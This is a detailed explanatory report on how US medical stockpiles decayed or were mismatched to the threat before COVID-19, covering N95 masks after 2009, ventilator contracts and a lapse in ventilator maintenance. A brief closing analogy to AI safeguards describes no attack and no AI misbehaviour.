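# Stockpile decay and preparing for the wrong threat: pandemic readiness before COVID-19 and its lessons for AI safeguards

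## What stockpiles are for and how they can fail

A strategic stockpile is a reserve of goods that a government keeps for an emergency in which ordinary suppliers could not deliver enough in time. Governments stockpile oil, metals, grain and medical supplies. Medical stockpiles hold medical countermeasures, which are products that help prevent, detect or treat harm in a health emergency, such as vaccines, antidotes, ventilators and masks. Several governments had paid for medical stockpiles for years before COVID-19 spread around the world in early 2020. When they needed the supplies, some found expired masks or unserviced ventilators. Others had supplies that were in good condition but intended for a different disease.

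*Toward a More Strategic National Stockpile* (Rule, 2021) traces Chinese food reserves back to at least 54 BC. It describes US stockpiling policy as mostly reactive, with the big advances coming just after a shortage had caused harm.

### Why markets run short

Some emergency goods, such as smallpox vaccine, have almost no ordinary buyers. CRS's *National Stockpiles*, a briefing from the research service of the US Congress, gives smallpox vaccine as an example of something local authorities are unlikely to store. Masks have a healthy everyday market, but it stops working well when everyone wants them in the same month.

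The N95 respirator, a fitted face mask that filters at least 95% of airborne particles, is the best-documented case. According to *Where There's a Will*, an economic analysis for the US National Academies by Ellis (2021), Americans used about 50 million a year before the pandemic and about 47 million a month in the spring of 2020, roughly eleven times the old rate. The price rose from about $1 to $7 or $8. High prices attract new producers, but Ellis judged that American factories need at least three months, and more likely six to nine, to raise output, and a stockpile is meant to cover that gap.

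Manufacturers could in principle keep spare machines ready instead, but someone would have to pay for them. A plant that runs at half capacity so that it can double output in a crisis needs roughly double the income per mask, and doubling output would not have come close to meeting demand in 2020. Ellis compared two ways of securing 600 million N95s, about six months' supply at pandemic rates: buying them abroad in advance at $1 each and paying $90 million a year for storage, or keeping American factories on standby to make them at $1.50 each. If the standby costs $65 million a year or more, the stockpile is cheaper no matter when the next pandemic arrives. If the standby costs $45 million a year, the stockpile is cheaper only if the pandemic comes within 15 years.

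Hospitals don't store the masks themselves, although doing so sounds like a reasonable bet. Rule put the yearly cost of storing a $1 mask with an assumed shelf life of five years at 29 cents: 5 cents for warehouse space, 4 cents in lost investment income and 20 cents in lost value as the mask ages. The expected benefit is the chance of a crisis in a given year multiplied by what the mask would then be worth. If it would be worth $8, storage breaks even when a crisis comes about once every 28 years.

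The law can weaken a hospital's incentive to stockpile, though. In April 2020 Pennsylvania's governor authorised the state to seize medical supplies and pay for them at the prices of early March. Rule calculates, using illustrative figures, that a hospital expecting to surrender its masks at $1 each would need a crisis every three and a half years to break even. Hospitals also bear only part of the harm when supplies run out, and very little of the loss from workers' deaths appears in their purchasing budgets. Ellis estimated that the lack of protective equipment (masks, gowns, gloves and face shields) may have caused 1,000 to 2,000 deaths among American health care staff and other essential workers in 2020, a loss of $5 billion to $10 billion on the usual valuation of a life.

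Hospitals had been moving towards smaller stores for about two decades, according to *Emergency preparedness*, an article on disaster planning in health care. They adopted just-in-time supply, which means holding the minimum needed to meet current demand and relying on frequent deliveries for the rest. This saves money on storage and waste, and in a normal year it doesn't harm patients. *Hospital preparedness for mass critical care during SARS-CoV-2 pandemic* puts the usual reserve at roughly 14 days of equipment at normal demand. If use rises elevenfold, as it did for N95s, that reserve lasts about 30 hours.

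Manufacturers worked the same way, so they had no spare supply to cover the shortage. American hospitals ended up buying protective equipment from paint stores, auto body suppliers and beauty salons, according to *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (2023), an audit by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG).

### The US stockpile in outline

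The US government's reserve is the Strategic National Stockpile. Congress voted the first $51 million in October 1998 and the health department set up the stockpile in 1999, so some accounts date its founding to 1998 and others to 1999. It was meant to defend against biological or chemical attack. It was first used in 2001, after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2022), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office.

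Those attacks greatly increased its budget. *The Strategic National Stockpile* (Kuiken and Gottron, 2023) lists appropriations of $52.0 million for fiscal year 2001 and $645.0 million for 2002. A 2002 law gave the stockpile its present name and a mission covering "a bioterrorist attack or other public health emergency". The phrase "other public health emergency" gave the health secretary broad discretion. Over the next two decades, officials sent supplies in response to hurricanes, the 2009 influenza pandemic, and the Ebola and Zika outbreaks. Yet the regular budget for 2019 was about 9% below that for 2009, after adjusting for inflation.

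Most of the goods sit in warehouses at undisclosed locations. Less than 5% are in "push packages", ready-loaded containers that can reach any part of the country within 12 hours of a decision to send them. ASPR, the health department's preparedness and response agency, has run the stockpile since October 2018. ASPR's *Emergency Preparedness and Response* page describes the stockpile's role as supplementing state and local supplies, and its contents as a "short-term, stopgap buffer".

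The federal stockpile was meant to supplement other reserves, but no law required states to keep their own, and HHS OIG found that they did not have the supplies on hand when the pandemic broke out. Hospitals relied on deliveries, and the federal stockpile bought less of what was normally available commercially. States, hospitals and the federal government were all relying on someone else to hold supplies. Much of this arrangement remains. ASPR's *Preparedness Starts with Ready Jurisdictions* (2026) calls local stockpiles the intended first source of commercially available products but acknowledges that they have no dedicated federal funding.

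### Decay, mismatch and sheer size

Decay is the loss of readiness over time through use, expiry, missed maintenance, lost staff or outdated information. Mismatch is readiness that works as designed but does not suit the threat that arrives. People often confuse both with a third failure, a stockpile that was too small from the start, but the three need different remedies. For example, spending more on the same items makes a stockpile bigger but does not fix a mismatch.

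A simple sum keeps them apart:

useful readiness = quantity held × share still working × share suited to the threat

The suited share should be measured only among items that still work, because otherwise a box that is both unusable and unsuited would be subtracted twice. The result must then be compared with demand, which is everything users will need from the stock before new supplies arrive.

Suppose a country has stockpiled 20 million masks, half of them respirators and half loose surgical masks, and 40% of each kind have perished. The disease that arrives spreads through the air, so hospital staff need respirators, and only 6 million are usable. Hospitals need 30 million before factories catch up, so the stockpile covers a fifth of demand. It would have covered a third if officials had replaced the perished masks on time, or two fifths if they had bought only respirators but still let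 40% perish. With both faults corrected, the country would have had 20 million usable respirators and still been 10 million short.

The American stockpile had used up masks in 2009 and not replaced them, which only partly explains the shortage during COVID-19. Kuiken and Gottron point out that a fully restocked reserve would probably have run out too, because its planners had never sized it for a long nationwide emergency. GAO found that insufficient quantities were a broader problem. The stockpile held most of the types of countermeasure that expert reviews had recommended, but often in smaller quantities than recommended, which officials blamed on the budget.

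The sum is crude because it treats each product separately. A ventilator is little use without sedatives and trained staff, so the number of patients who can be treated depends on whichever of the things they need is scarcest.

Decay is hard to avoid because replacing expired goods is expensive. If goods last five years, a fifth of them need replacing every year, so a budget of $100 million a year can sustain at most $500 million of stock, and less once warehouse rent is paid. Every new product adds to the replacement cost. Stockpile officials told GAO that for many years much of their appropriation had gone to maintaining existing inventory, with little left for additions. *Personal protective equipment stockpile practices* (Walker, Toner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 publications and 125 national reports on emergency stocks and found reports of expired items in several countries.

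Walker and colleagues identified four ways to reduce the waste: storing reusable equipment, testing old stock to extend its official life, returning expired goods to suppliers, and rotating stock so that hospitals use the oldest goods and fresh ones replace them. Rotation has the most appeal, but its results vary widely. Taiwan refreshes its masks and gowns for between a quarter and a half of their purchase price. Australia, which rotated only one type of respirator, expected to save less than 1% of its costs over ten years.

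A stockpile can be too large to rotate before it expires. Ellis's 600 million N95s would take twelve years to pass through a market that normally absorbs 50 million a year, and the masks in Rule's hypothetical example expire after five. The US stockpile had the same problem with some oral antibiotics, because it needed more than its suppliers could expect to sell on before the drugs expired. Ellis's comparison with standby factories doesn't separately list the cost of replacing expired stock, so it probably understates the cost of stockpiling.

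### Why influenza was a poor guide to COVID-19

A mismatch between a stockpile and the threat is harder to see in advance, since every item passes inspection. In the years before 2020, the most common cause was planning for influenza. Walker and colleagues note that Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom designed their reserves of protective equipment for an influenza pandemic, and the UK's wider plan was also designed for one. South Korea's reserve, by contrast, had equipment for all eleven of the country's priority infectious diseases.

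Planners had decent reasons to focus on influenza. It had caused most disease outbreaks in the United States since 1900, as HHS OIG acknowledged, and the most recent pandemic before COVID-19. Much of what planners need for influenza, such as masks, gloves and hospital beds, is useful against any respiratory infection. But influenza and COVID-19 differ in ways that affect the rest of the plan.

One difference between influenza and COVID-19 is the incubation time, the interval between infection and first symptoms. It is typically about two days for influenza. For the original strain of COVID-19 it was about five days, and occasionally as long as two weeks. This affects contact tracing, in which health workers find the people an infected person has met and ask them to stay at home. With influenza, those contacts are often infecting others before tracers reach them. Tracers had a few more days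 with COVID-19, so they had a realistic chance of breaking chains of infection if somebody identified the first case quickly.

Presymptomatic transmission is the spread of an infection by people who do not yet have symptoms. People with influenza can spread it before they feel ill, usually for about a day, but planners treated symptoms as a good enough sign of who was infectious. COVID-19 infections were hard to identify because the virus spread readily in the days before people felt ill, and some carriers never felt ill. Temperature checks and advice to stay at home when sick miss these people, but a laboratory test can find them.

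American planners had not provided for this. HHS OIG found that they had no requirement for diagnostic testing because they expected a disease that would be recognizable by its symptoms. According to GAO's inventory figures, the stockpile held no swabs or other testing supplies before the pandemic, and ASPR added them only in late 2020. The quantity of test equipment in the sum above was therefore zero, however well everything else was maintained.

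The diseases also differed in which drugs and vaccines were available. Influenza has antiviral drugs, which the US stockpile held, and manufacturers make a new influenza vaccine every year. When a new strain appeared in April 2009, they adapted their existing process and delivered the first doses that October. An influenza plan can therefore treat masks and school closures as temporary measures for the months before a vaccine arrives. In January 2020, no regulator had approved an antiviral or a vaccine for any human coronavirus, and no manufacturer was making a seasonal coronavirus vaccine that it could adapt.

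These expectations made up a threat model, meaning the stated assumptions behind a defence about what could cause harm, how, and how badly. AI safeguards are measures meant to stop an AI system from causing harm, such as misuse filters and refusal training. They can decay because models, users and attack methods keep changing after developers have tested the safeguards. They can also be mismatched to the threat, because developers build them for the dangers they expect and a different one may arrive.

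## US masks used in 2009 and not replaced

The US mask reserve is the best-known example of stockpile decay. It was large for about three years, but then the government used most of the masks and did not replace them.

In 2006 officials were preparing for H5N1, a bird influenza virus that had become established in poultry in parts of the world and often killed the few people who caught it. Congress approved emergency funding for influenza, and the Strategic National Stockpile spent part of it on 104 million N95 respirators and 52 million surgical masks. The N95s were mainly for health care workers. Hospitals put surgical masks on patients to reduce the spread of virus. The purchase figures come from *Personal Protective Equipment Supply Chain*, a 2017 article on supply problems in earlier emergencies by Patel, D'Alessandro and colleagues, including Greg Burel, then the stockpile's director.

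According to Patel and colleagues, the buyers meant the 2006 purchase only to begin closing a large gap. HHS OIG later wrote that the stockpile had not held large quantities of protective equipment before the 2014 Ebola outbreak, but that can't be right, since Holdren, Cassel and colleagues (2020) also record the 2006 purchase in *Recommendations for the National Strategic Pandemic Stockpile*.

### The 2009 release and the calls to restock

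The next pandemic came from a different influenza virus, H1N1. Laboratories found the first American case on 15 April 2009. Eleven days later the government declared an emergency and began sending the states a quarter of the stockpile's influenza supplies, in proportion to their populations. In October, the month the epidemic peaked, the health department authorised the release of another 59.5 million N95s.

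Hospitals needed the stockpiled masks because their usual suppliers could not keep up with orders. Many hospitals had ordered far more than they were using, in case the pandemic got worse. Distributors could fill only part of each order, so some hospitals placed orders with several suppliers at once. Manufacturers could not tell real demand from duplicate orders, and they risked being left with unsold masks if they expanded production. Patel and colleagues report a backlog of two to three years.

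The stockpile's masks helped, but they were often not the models that hospitals had tested on their staff. Hospitals do these tests because an N95 has to seal against the face. Some states also had their own reserves. California had bought 50 million N95s, nearly half as many as the federal government, and had decided to release up to half of them, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *CDPH Delivering Millions of N95 Respirators* (2009).

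Calls to restock began before the pandemic was over. The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*, a reprint of a Washington Post story from March 2020, reports that the International Safety Equipment Association urged "immediate action" in mid-2009 and warned of significant shortages in another pandemic. The association represents mask manufacturers, who stood to profit from restocking. The story also reports that the Association of State and Territorial Health Officials, which did not sell masks, made the same recommendation in a federally funded report in 2010. An H1N1 task force also advised the Obama administration to replace the masks, according to newspaper reports summarised by Lucas (2020) in *After Last Pandemic, Task Force Advised Obama to Avert Shortage of Masks*.

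The Obama administration had more than seven years to act on this advice and the Trump administration had three, but neither restored the reserve. Hospitals faced the same problem on a smaller scale. Marill (2014) reported that respirators they had stored for the 2009 pandemic were expiring and would be expensive to replace.

Patel and colleagues described how to spread the cost by buying a fifth of the target every year and replacing the oldest batch each year from the sixth. For a target of 104 million, that means buying about 21 million masks a year. At Ellis's prices of $1 a mask and 15 cents per mask a year for storage, the programme would have cost about $36 million a year, or 6% of a stockpile budget of roughly $600 million. The stockpile could have afforded this, but only by spending less on something else, because one-off emergency funds had paid for the original masks and the regular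 budget was fairly flat.

### What the published figures count

News reports differ on how many N95s were released in 2009. Domestic Preparedness, a journal for emergency managers, reports 85.1 million. CBS News' *Face mask shortage in stockpile becomes political issue in election year* reports 39 million in the spring and 59.5 million later in the year, for a total of about 98.5 million, and describes them all as N95s.

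The totals of 85 million and 98 million differ in how they count the spring shipment. *The 2009 H1N1 Pandemic* (2010), a summary by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which ran the stockpile at the time, describes the 39 million shipped that spring as "masks and respirators". That is a quarter of the 156 million masks of both kinds, and would have been 26 million N95s and 13 million surgical masks. Adding the 26 million to October's 59.5 million gives 85.5 million, so about 85 million is the right figure for N95s, and 98 million includes surgical masks. The sources still disagree slightly, because Patel and colleagues say that 75% of the N95s went out, which would be 78 million. Between 19 million and 26 million N95s were left.

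For early 2020, the best-supported count is 12 million N95s in date, 5 million N95s past their expiry dates and 30 million surgical masks. The Press Democrat gives all three numbers, and Federation of American Scientists' *Much-needed supplies for responding to COVID-19 remain limited* confirms that the 12 million were unexpired. Most of the other figures in circulation are versions of these:

- **30 million "masks"**, in the CBS report, are the surgical masks alone. Akpan (2020), in *U.S. has only a fraction of the medical supplies it needs*, separates them from the 12 million respirators.
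- **35 million N95s** was a mistake by Robert Kadlec, the head of ASPR, at a Senate hearing. The health department corrected it to 42 million N95s and surgical masks together, according to The Daily Beast.
- **13 million N95s** is the figure in Biesecker (2020), in *U.S. federal stockpile of medical protective gear is almost empty*, an Associated Press report. It may be a fuller count of the same stock. If the 12 million N95s that the stockpile shipped in March were 90% of what it had, the total was a little over 13 million.
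- **24 million N95s** in January 2020 appears in Michigan Public's *A Revamped Strategic National Stockpile Still Can't Match The Pandemic's Latest Surge*, an NPR investigation. This one doesn't fit, even with the expired masks included.

Masks bought in 2006 with a five-year life would have expired in about 2011. Most of the 12 million in-date masks must therefore have been bought later, unless they were models with no stated shelf life. If H1N1 had never appeared, the government would have owned 104 million N95s by 2020, but nearly all of them would have been long out of date.

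Expired masks might still have worked. Greenawald, Moore and Yorio (2020), in *Inhalation and Exhalation Resistance and Filtration Performance of Stockpiled Air-Purifying Respirators*, tested 3,971 respirators from ten American stockpiles, one of them federal. The respirators dated from 2003 to 2013, and every model with a stated shelf life had passed it, but 98% of the respirators still met the federal standards for filtration and ease of breathing. The researchers did not test how well the old masks sealed against a face. Storage conditions also varied a lot, and one stockpile had kept its masks in an outdoor trailer for years, with mould on the boxes. The result suggests that a mask's expiry date is a cautious guide. If officials had kept masks for ten years, the restocking programme would have needed to buy only half as many each year.

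### The inspector general's audit

In October 2023 HHS OIG published its audit of how the stockpile performed from January to June 2020. The auditors interviewed officials from the stockpile, ASPR, the CDC and two other agencies, and read their documents. They judged the stockpile's operations against federal internal control standards, and its strategy against a law requiring agencies to set goals and plan how to meet them.

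The verdict on operations was favourable. In January and February the stockpile mostly sent supplies in response to approved requests. In early March the requests became too numerous for this, so ASPR switched to a plan based on the influenza plan, which gives each state a share according to its population. Between 11 and 24 March the stockpile shipped about 90% of its pandemic-related stock in three rounds, including roughly 12 million N95s, 30 million other face masks, 6 million face shields, 5 million surgical gowns and 16 million pairs of gloves. It kept the rest for federal medical staff.

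HHS OIG concluded that the stockpile "was not equipped to handle the COVID-19 pandemic". By mid-March, it had requests for millions of items it did not have. The auditors attributed this largely to decisions outside the stockpile's control, such as its funding and what other bodies told it to buy. The official plans and reviews that guided its purchases were also out of date.

The two verdicts are compatible, because a stockpile can ship everything it holds within two weeks and still have held far too little. But the operational test was narrow. HHS OIG mainly checked whether staff had followed established procedures, and when a procedure divides masks by population, the places an epidemic hits first get nothing extra. The auditors did not review ASPR leadership's decisions, so their favourable verdict doesn't show whether the masks should have gone out sooner.

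The deliveries also had problems. On 19 March the White House put the Federal Emergency Management Agency in charge of the response, replacing the health department. State officials then received conflicting information, and some shipments reached state warehouses when nobody was there to receive them.

### Would a full reserve have been enough?

Kadlec told the Senate that the country would need 3.5 billion N95s in a full-blown pandemic. The reserve's 12 million were 0.3% of that, and a fully restored reserve of 104 million would have been 3%. On these numbers, the 92 million masks that were not replaced account for under 3% of the shortfall, and the rest arose because even a full reserve would have been far too small.

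That comparison depends on what the 3.5 billion covers. The War Zone's *N95 Mask Shortage Is A Horrific Manifestation Of America's Crazy "Defense" Priorities* quotes the New York Times as saying it is for "the course of a year". The number matches the upper end of the main estimate, 1.7 billion to 3.5 billion, in *Potential Demand for Respirators and Surgical Masks During a Hypothetical Influenza Pandemic*, a CDC modelling study by Carias, Rainisch and colleagues (2015). Carias and colleagues assumed that 20% or 30% of Americans would fall ill, and estimated how many respirators their carers would use. Each intensive care patient, for example, would see 12 to 16 staff a day, with a fresh respirator for each visit. Ambulance crews, police officers and clinic staff would use four a day. The 3.5 billion figure was for a severe pandemic that lasted 41 to 45 weeks, so "a year" is roughly right.

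Steven Adams, the stockpile's acting director, said that a full-scale influenza pandemic would probably take 300 million masks a month, according to *Why Even A Huge Medical Stockpile Will Be Of Limited Use* (2020), an NPR report carried by WUSF. This roughly matches the 3.5 billion figure, which comes to 292 million a month over a year. At Adams's rate, 12 million N95s would last a little over a day, and 104 million about ten days.

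But a year's demand is a harsh standard, because the stock only has to last until factories can meet demand, which Ellis expected to take at least three months. Demand also depends heavily on how hospitals use their masks. Carias and colleagues found that the country would need about 76% fewer respirators if staff wore the same one for several patients. If clinic staff and emergency crews also switched to surgical masks, the country would need only 20 million to 169 million N95s for the whole pandemic.

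The share that each reserve would have covered therefore varies enormously:

| Demand | N95s needed | Covered by 12 million | Covered by 104 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole severe pandemic, normal use | 3.5 billion | 0.3% | 3% |
| Three months at Adams's rate | 900 million | 1% | 12% |
| Whole pandemic, with reuse (Carias and colleagues) | 410–840 million | 1–3% | 12–25% |
| Whole pandemic, with reuse and surgical masks (Carias and colleagues) | 20–169 million | 7–60% | 62% to all |
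| Three months at the actual rate of spring 2020 (Ellis) | 141 million | 9% | 74% |

The bottom row is closest to what happened. Actual use that spring was far below the 300 million a month in the plans because no more N95s were available. According to Biesecker, hospitals that would normally have given staff a new mask for each patient often issued one to last for days. On 10 March the CDC told hospitals that surgical masks were an acceptable alternative when respirators ran short.

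How much the failure to replace the masks mattered depends on the standard of protection. The stockpile was far too small in 2006 to let every health care worker change respirators between patients, and it would still have been far too small in 2020 if every mask had been replaced. But the missing 92 million masks mattered a great deal if the aim was to make rationing bearable until factories caught up, because they would have covered about two months of actual use, on top of what the factories were still delivering.

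Rationing also has limits. Carias and colleagues assumed that staff would follow the reuse rules perfectly, which they thought might be unrealistic. Their scenarios with tighter rationing also required as many as 894 million surgical masks, and the stockpile had 30 million. Buying enough N95s for normal use was never realistic, because a reserve of 3.5 billion with a five-year life would cost about $1.2 billion a year to maintain at Ellis's prices, twice the stockpile's entire budget.

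### The managers' defence

The stockpile's managers had a reasonable argument for leaving masks out. Burel told the Senate in June 2020 that because money was short, the interagency body that recommends what to stockpile had advised against buying protective equipment and other goods available on the ordinary market. The stockpile concentrated on products that nobody could obtain quickly in an emergency, including some drugs for which it is the only buyer.

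Nicole Lurie, who led ASPR from 2009 to 2017, gave CBS News a related explanation. She said her office had funded the development of better, reusable masks that the government could then stockpile. Officials also had a process for checking the national inventory and raising production at the first sign of trouble. The market they were relying on looked large. Patel and colleagues cite an estimate that the United States routinely produced 1.5 billion N95s a year. That is thirty times Ellis's figure for annual use, so the two figures almost certainly measure different things, although demand from other industries may account for some of the difference.

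The approach seemed to work during the Ebola outbreak of 2014. Orders for some protective products rose to between 10 and 200 times normal, and suppliers coped by redirecting goods to the few hospitals with a suspected case. But Patel and colleagues warned that this might not work in a more widespread emergency. In a pandemic every hospital is short at once, so suppliers can't divert goods from one to supply another.

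H1N1 had been a better test of the market, which developed a two-year backlog of masks even though the pandemic was fairly mild. This was strong evidence that the government could not count on buying masks when it needed them. Many of the masks and their raw materials also came from abroad, and Patel and colleagues pointed out that foreign governments might keep them for their own people.

In August 2019 the health department rehearsed this problem in Crimson Contagion, a four-day exercise in which federal agencies and several states responded to an imaginary outbreak of bird influenza. Participants found that the world's factories could not make enough protective equipment to meet American demand, and that countries would hold on to their own supplies. The United States made so little of this equipment itself that it would struggle to restock. Kadlec later told NPR that the exercise had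 made clear that the stockpile was understocked and underfunded.

ASPR issued its report on the exercise in January 2020, the month of the first reported American COVID-19 cases. HHS OIG accepted that agencies had no time to act on it. That is fair for the exercise itself, but official reviews of the H1N1 and Ebola responses had already given its main warning, that the US needed domestic factories that could meet demand in an emergency. The market argument was a good reason to put smallpox vaccine ahead of masks when money was tight. But it gave the managers little reason to expect that masks would be available in a pandemic, and after 2009 they had evidence that masks would not be.

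Lurie's version of the plan also required early buying. She told CBS that the time to check inventories and raise production was late December 2019 or early January 2020. PBS's *U.S. 'wasted' months before preparing for virus pandemic* (2020) carried an Associated Press review of purchasing contracts, which found that federal agencies waited until mid-March to place bulk orders. By early March the price of N95s had more than tripled. The health department placed its first bulk order on 12 March, a day after the stockpile began shipping its supplies, and large deliveries were not due until the end of April.

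## US ventilators: delayed purchases and lapsed maintenance

The US government relied on the market for masks, but it did not expect the market to supply ventilators in a pandemic. From 2008 it tried to have an inexpensive ventilator designed for the stockpile, but by March 2020 it had received none. Meanwhile, about an eighth of the ventilators it already owned were out of service.

A ventilator is a machine that breathes for patients whose lungs are failing, or helps them breathe. Staff set the size or pressure of each breath, the number of breaths a minute, the share of oxygen in the air, and the pressure that stays in the lungs between breaths. The pressure between breaths keeps the lungs' air sacs from collapsing, which is especially important in acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe lung failure in which patients can't take in enough oxygen. Some patients need a ventilator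 for several weeks.

### Why planners wanted a cheap ventilator

After the anthrax letters of 2001 and outbreaks of bird flu in Asia, American planners worried that a pandemic or an attack could cause ARDS in very large numbers of people. The CDC began stockpiling a few thousand ventilators. But government studies suggested that hospitals would also run short of technicians to operate them, ProPublica reported in March 2020. Experts wanted a portable ventilator that was simpler than a hospital model and quicker to make.

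In 2008, BARDA, the health department office that pays companies to develop medical countermeasures, asked for bids to supply a ventilator that health workers with little or no training in breathing support could use. It wanted the machine to cost less than $2,000, if possible. Bidders had to show that they could get enough parts to make 1,700 a month and 10,000 in six months, and promise to honour government contracts during a pandemic. BARDA correctly foresaw that parts would be scarce and that other customers would compete for the machines.

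### Two contracts and no ventilators

Only a couple of companies bid. In September 2010 BARDA signed a $6.4 million contract with Newport Medical Instruments, a small Californian manufacturer, to be paid in stages as the work progressed. In May 2012 Covidien, a much larger device company, bought Newport for $108 million. Rick Crawford, the ventilator's lead designer, told ProPublica that Covidien asked him to finish the project without any staff, so he took a job elsewhere. A former BARDA official said that Covidien kept raising problems and asking for more money. BARDA added almost $2 million, but Covidien abandoned the project.

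Medtronic, which bought Covidien in 2015, said that Newport's prototype could not have met the government's specification or price, and that the government had kept all the designs and equipment. Both accounts could be true. The contract was worth about 6% of what Covidien had just paid for Newport, so Covidien had little reason to keep working on a troubled prototype.

BARDA's second attempt was with Philips, the Dutch electronics and medical equipment company. In September 2014 Philips's American subsidiary agreed to develop a ventilator within three years for $13.8 million. Once the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared the design, the government could buy 10,000 ventilators at $3,280 each, or $32.8 million in all. Philips would have 21 months from the order to deliver them in four batches of 2,500, with the first due after nine months.

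Development ran late, and the government kept extending the deadline. The dates below come from the House Subcommittee on Economic and Consumer Policy's *The Trump Administration's Failures in Contract Management and Inept Negotiation* (2020), a staff report based on contracts and emails that Philips handed over.

| Contract terms | Development due | All 10,000 due |
|---|---|---|
| Original contract, September 2014 | September 2017 | June 2019 |
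| Extension by the Obama administration, August 2016 | February 2018 | November 2019 |
| Three extensions by the Trump administration, 2017–2019 | September 2019 | June 2021 |
| Change to the delivery terms, March 2020 | (finished) | September 2022 |

The FDA cleared the ventilator, the Trilogy Evo Universal, in July 2019, and the health department ordered all 10,000 on 19 September. ProPublica first reported, citing a Philips spokesman, that the original delivery deadline was September 2022. The contract documents show that the department agreed to that date only in March 2020, after the pandemic had started.

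The department loosened Philips's delivery schedule while trying to get the ventilators sooner. On 21 January 2020, the day of the first reported American case, Philips emailed the department and offered to speed up delivery. The department did not take up the offer until 4 March. Philips then proposed a contract change that it said would help, and officials agreed the next day. On 10 March they asked how much time the change would save. Philips could not commit to delivering any earlier, but the department signed anyway. The new terms removed the intermediate deadlines, so Philips no longer had to deliver any ventilators before September 2022. It delivered 200 in June 2020, when the old terms would have required 2,500.

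Philips was making other ventilators at the time. The FDA had cleared a commercial version, the Trilogy Evo, on the same day as the stockpile version, and Philips was selling it around the world. Its American plants made about 500 ventilators of all kinds a week in 2019 and 1,000 a week in early 2020, so the stockpile's order equaled 10 to 20 weeks of total output. Steve Klink, the Philips spokesman, said the company had never mass-produced the stockpile version and would have needed time-consuming trial runs. He also said the real limit was parts, because a hospital ventilator has 650 of them from more than 100 suppliers. The health department did not dispute that Philips could put its commercial customers first.

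The House subcommittee, which had a Democratic chairman, was too confident in concluding that all 10,000 ventilators would have been in the stockpile before the pandemic if the Trump administration had held Philips to the earlier terms. The government could not buy a ventilator that the FDA had not cleared, and refusing an extension would not have finished the design. It might have made Philips work faster, or it might have ended the project, as Newport's had ended. Even if officials had placed the order on the day of clearance, the first 2,500 ventilators would have been due in April 2020. The delays clearly caused by the department were the two months between clearance and order and the six weeks in which it did not answer Philips's offer.

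### The maintenance lapse

Besides missing the Philips ventilators, the stockpile had a problem with decay in the ventilators it already held. It had about 19,000, most of them around ten years old. Ventilators need regular servicing even when unused, and many need their batteries kept charged.

The New York Times' *A Ventilator Stockpile, With One Hitch* (2020) revealed on 1 April that this servicing had stopped. Vyaire, the maker of one of the stockpile's main models, had maintained some of the ventilators until its contract ran out in late August 2019. The health department gave a broader $38 million contract to another company, Agiliti. Vyaire then filed a bid protest, a formal challenge to the award, and the department ordered Agiliti to stop work before it had begun. Agiliti won again on 24 January 2020. Its chief executive said that he did not know who had been responsible for the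 machines during the five months in between, "or if anybody was responsible". 2,109 ventilators were still unavailable on 1 April.

The department replied that these ventilators had been in maintenance "as part of the normal process", according to CNN's *Thousands of ventilators in maintenance as government struggles to meet needs*. That is partly fair, since a large fleet always has some machines under maintenance, and the New York Times acknowledged that the faults might have predated the lapse. Without a figure for a normal year, nobody can tell how many of the 2,109 were out of service because of the contract dispute. But a five-month halt to maintenance is not normal, and the department's spokeswoman did not answer questions about what had happened during it.

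CNN counted 16,600 ventilators ready for use and 2,425 out of service, so 13% of the fleet was unavailable. On 1 April, 2,109 were still unavailable, or 11% of the same fleet. CNN also reported that about 20% of the reserve was out of action, but that figure is too high for the whole fleet because it compared the broken machines with the 10,000 or so ventilators that remained after the government had shipped thousands to the states.

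Some of the ventilators counted as ready also had faults. California's governor said 170 sent to Los Angeles did not work, although federal officials said the only problem was external batteries. NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital told CNN that the 220 it received needed repair, and another New York hospital group found hoses and stands missing. A Vyaire vice president said his company was not seeing machines that were "truly or fundamentally broken", but that the ventilators had probably not been maintained. Vyaire had lost the maintenance contract, so it had a reason to find fault with the upkeep, but it had also made many of the machines.

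The idle ventilators probably did not leave the country short. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *COVID-19* (2020) reports that by 12 April the federal government had shipped or was shipping 10,888 ventilators and still had 6,724 in the stockpile. Officials were holding these back, and told states to expect a delivery only when patients would otherwise die within 72 hours. Under that rule, a ventilator that arrived without its oxygen hose was more dangerous than one still in the workshop, because the hospital had almost no time to fix it.

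Disputes over the maintenance work continued. According to GAO's *Vyaire Medical, Inc* (2023), Vyaire challenged the terms of a later contract in 2021, and the department withdrew and rewrote them. Vyaire protested twice more after the department rejected its bid, and lost in March 2023. The rewritten terms gave a new contractor six months to take over, which prevents a gap in maintenance only if the old contractor keeps working in the meantime.

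### The emergency orders of 2020

At the end of March 2020, President Trump promised 100,000 new ventilators within 100 days. ASPR signed ten contracts over the next two months to buy about 198,000 ventilators for nearly $2.9 billion, according to HHS OIG's *HHS Did Not Fully Comply With Federal Requirements*. That was ten times the number in the stockpile, and more than the roughly 160,000 in the entire American health system when the outbreak began.

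The largest contract by value was with Philips. On 7 April the department agreed to buy 43,000 ventilators at $15,000 each. Nearly all of them were the Trilogy EV300, a hospital version of the machine the department had ordered for $3,280 seven months earlier. The first 2,500 were due by the end of May, but New York's worst weeks were in late March and early April. Lurie, the former head of ASPR, told ProPublica that the price was "profiteering" and that most of the ventilators would come too late for this pandemic.

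The House Subcommittee on Economic and Consumer Policy found the EV300 "functionally identical" to the cheaper stockpile version. It also found no sign that the White House negotiators, led by trade adviser Peter Navarro, had tried to bargain. Philips proposed a total of $646,683,750, and the government agreed to it. The subcommittee put the overpayment at up to $504 million, based on a price difference of $11,720 per ventilator for 43,000 ventilators.

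Philips rejected these conclusions. Its chief executive said the company had not raised prices to profit from the crisis, and a spokesman told ProPublica that the list price was $21,000 and that $15,000 reflected the cost of faster delivery. In an earlier statement, Philips (2020) said it had spent more than the government on developing the stockpile version and had taken the public funding into account when it set the $3,280 price. The White House called the staff report "misleading", but the House Subcommittee on Economic and Consumer Policy (2020) complained in a letter to Navarro that the White House gave no evidence.

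The subcommittee was probably right that the EV300 and the stockpile version of the Trilogy Evo were alike. *The US Strategic National Stockpile Ventilators in Coronavirus Disease 2019*, a review by Branson, Dichter and other intensive care and disaster specialists, ranked the EV300 above the ordinary Trilogy Evo, partly because only the EV300 could run on a hospital's high-pressure oxygen. But the stockpile version came with an oxygen blender, which the ordinary Evo appears to have lacked.

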